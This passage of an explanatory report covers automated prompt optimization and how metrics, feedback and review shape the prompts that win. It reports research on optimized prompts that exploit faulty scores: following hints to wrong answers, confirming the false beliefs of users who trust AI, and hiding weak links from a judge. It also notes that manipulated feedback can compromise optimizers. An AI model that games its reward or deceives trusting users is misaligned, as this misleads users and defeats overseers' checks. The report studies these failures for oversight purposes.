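Feedback text and the score can reflect different objectives. Suppose the shop's staff praise full explanations in their comments, but the metric still counts closed tickets. In GEPA, the comments would influence which prompts the optimizer model writes, and the number of closed tickets would determine which prompts are kept. In TextGrad without validation, the comments alone would shape the final prompt.

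Outsiders can also influence the optimized prompt if their text enters the traces or feedback. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found that optimizers are more vulnerable to manipulated feedback than to manipulated task inputs.

The meta-prompt can change the outcome even when the data and criterion stay the same. Singhal and colleagues tested a version of PrefPO in which they instructed the optimizer model to make minimal changes. They used 148 prompts from an instruction-following benchmark, chosen because GPT-4o sometimes failed them.

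| | PrefPO | With minimal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length compared with the original | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Prompts flagged for shortcuts | 37% | 31% |
| Prompts that passed all 20 test runs | 82.4% | 75.7% |

The extra instruction produced shorter prompts and somewhat fewer shortcuts, but it lowered the pass rate. Someone who saw only the scores would notice the drop without knowing its cause.

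### The optimizer model's idea of "better"

A request to improve a prompt leaves room for interpretation. In an example from Google's documentation, the original prompt tells a model to act as a chef and use the supplied facts to give "a single and correct answer with some explanation". The optimized version replaces this with a "clear, concise, and informative answer" that will help a culinary intern excel, and drops the explicit requirement to be correct. The example has no scores, so it doesn't show whether answers became less accurate, but a builder who cared most about accuracy might object to the new wording.

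The optimizer model's interpretation matters most when there is no metric. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* describes a tool that can rewrite a prompt to follow "current best practices" without any task data. OpenAI's view of a good prompt then replaces the customer's score.

The choice of optimizer model can matter more than the choice of judge. Singhal and colleagues began with GPT-4o in both roles. Using GPT-5 as the optimizer improved results by 11.5%, while using it as the judge improved them by 6.1%. The comparison measures the models' skill, so it doesn't show whether they apply different standards for a good prompt.

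### The acceptance rule and the decision to deploy

Google's optimizer can combine up to three metrics, with weights that the customer sets. Suppose the shop uses both measures from the ticket example.

| Weight on closures | Weight on solved problems | Score for "Explain the next step" | Score for "Assure the customer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 68.0 | 66.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 68.4 | 70.2 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight to closures changes which prompt wins. The change is one line in a configuration file, and a report that gives only the combined score would not show its effect on customers.

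The builder normally has the final say on deploying a prompt. OpenAI advises customers to evaluate and review every optimized prompt by hand first, because a prompt that is better overall can still do worse on particular inputs.

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* shows developers how to automate the optimization loop, using an agent that drafts regulatory documents for drug companies as its example. If an automated loop deploys each winning prompt without human approval, the acceptance rule alone determines which prompts go into use. A flaw in the metric can then affect customers before anyone reads the prompt.

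It may also be hard to find out later who changed what. Singhal and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners failed to document 78% of prompt changes.

### What hosted optimizers leave to the customer

OpenAI and Google both run optimizers as a service. The provider's software rewrites the prompt, and the customer supplies most of what defines success.

| Service | What the customer supplies |
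|---|---|
| OpenAI's optimizer with a dataset | At least three examples with responses, each with a human annotation or an automatic grade. Written critiques are optional but recommended. |
| Google's data-driven optimizer | Sample prompts, one or more metrics, and the choice of target model. Google recommends 50 to 100 samples, though as few as five can work. |
| Google's few-shot optimizer | Prompts and responses, with either target responses or a record of which grading criteria each response met. |

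According to OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets*, the customer's annotations are the "ground truth" for how the model should behave. Google Cloud's *Few-shot prompt optimizer* also relies on the customer's judgement of which responses fell short. If a shop marked every closed ticket as good, either service would give it a prompt that closes tickets.

Google's data-driven optimizer also lets users protect part of a prompt from rewriting. The shop could protect the sentence "Tell customers how to reopen a ticket." The wording would stay the same, but the optimizer could still weaken its effect by adding an assurance elsewhere in the prompt that makes customers less likely to reopen a ticket.

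OpenAI is withdrawing the version of its optimizer that uses datasets. It scheduled the underlying Evals platform to become read-only on October 31, 2026, and to shut down on November 30. OpenAI is also ending its service for storing reusable prompts on November 30 and recommends that customers move their prompts into their own application code. Customers who do this become responsible for recording which version of a prompt is in use and who approved it.

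### What the model developer still controls

The developer's training limits what any prompt can achieve, because the loop can only draw out behaviour that the fixed weights allow. Trained refusals can survive optimization. In one example from *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), a small Llama model still refused a harmful request when given a prompt written by GEPA. One example is weak evidence of how well refusals hold up in general. Refusals also offer little protection in the ticket case, because a model has no obvious reason to refuse an instruction to reassure customers.

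The developer also decides how long a hosted model remains available. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 Mini, the target in the inverted-reward experiment, on December 11, 2026, so a shop with a prompt optimized for that model would have to switch to another. On January 6, 2027, OpenAI will also stop letting existing customers create new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform, so prompts will become a more important way for them to adapt its models.

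Usage rules can prohibit an outcome whether a person or an optimization loop wrote the prompt, but they may be hard to enforce when each instruction looks ordinary. Even if the developer can inspect the shop's prompt, it would need to know how tickets close to see why an assurance that the matter is settled could be a problem.

Whether a law on modified models covers a prompt depends on how the law defines modification. A test based on the computing power used for further training would not cover prompt optimization, which doesn't train the weights. Even GPT-5 Mini's collapse on AIME would not count as a modification under it. A law on misleading customers could still apply, since it would concern what the assistant told them.

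### Reading the prompt as a check

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested whether a stored prompt reveals that a system has learned to exploit its score. They used GEPA and reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately faulty scores.

| Task | What the score rewarded |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint towards a wrong answer | Following the hint when there was one |
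| Conversations with users who hold false beliefs | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically and correcting the others |
| Chains of linked words, with a self-critique | Hiding weak links from the judge |

Most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the strategy openly. One told the model to look through a user's history for signs of blind trust and, if it found them, to confirm the user's false belief. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their strategies less consistently in their written reasoning, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

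The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. The faulty score generally fell, exploitation became less common, and performance on the real objective improved.

The tasks Biddulph and Carroll chose favoured this approach, because a model could exploit the score without reasoning about it in writing. On two of the three tasks, even the best prompt scored lower than reinforcement learning, although showing GEPA examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap.

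A prompt may also show no sign of bad behaviour that the target model already has. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-critique even before optimization began. GEPA did not need to add an instruction to skip it, so a reader could have found nothing wrong with the prompt. Likewise, if the shop's model already tells customers too readily that a matter is settled, the optimized prompt need not contain an instruction to do so.

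Deleting the obvious instruction sometimes left harmless-looking text that still encouraged exploitation. One prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model more likely to copy an answer from a fake script in the question. Another recommended words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model then tended to support users' false beliefs with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could probably spot such remnants. The trivia in the AIME prompt would be harder to spot.

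Reviewers are less likely to read a long prompt carefully. On the instruction-following tasks, TextGrad's prompts averaged 14.7 times the length of the originals. In one case, its prompt was 4,002 characters long and PrefPO's was 350, and both passed every test.

Experienced readers may also disagree about the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers to rate prompts for readability, clarity of specification and ease of maintenance. The raters' agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging quality, so the result doesn't show how well they would find an exploit.

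None of these experiments followed reviewers through months of routine updates. If the shop's loop revised a long prompt every week and ticket closures kept rising, the manager might start approving changes after a glance.
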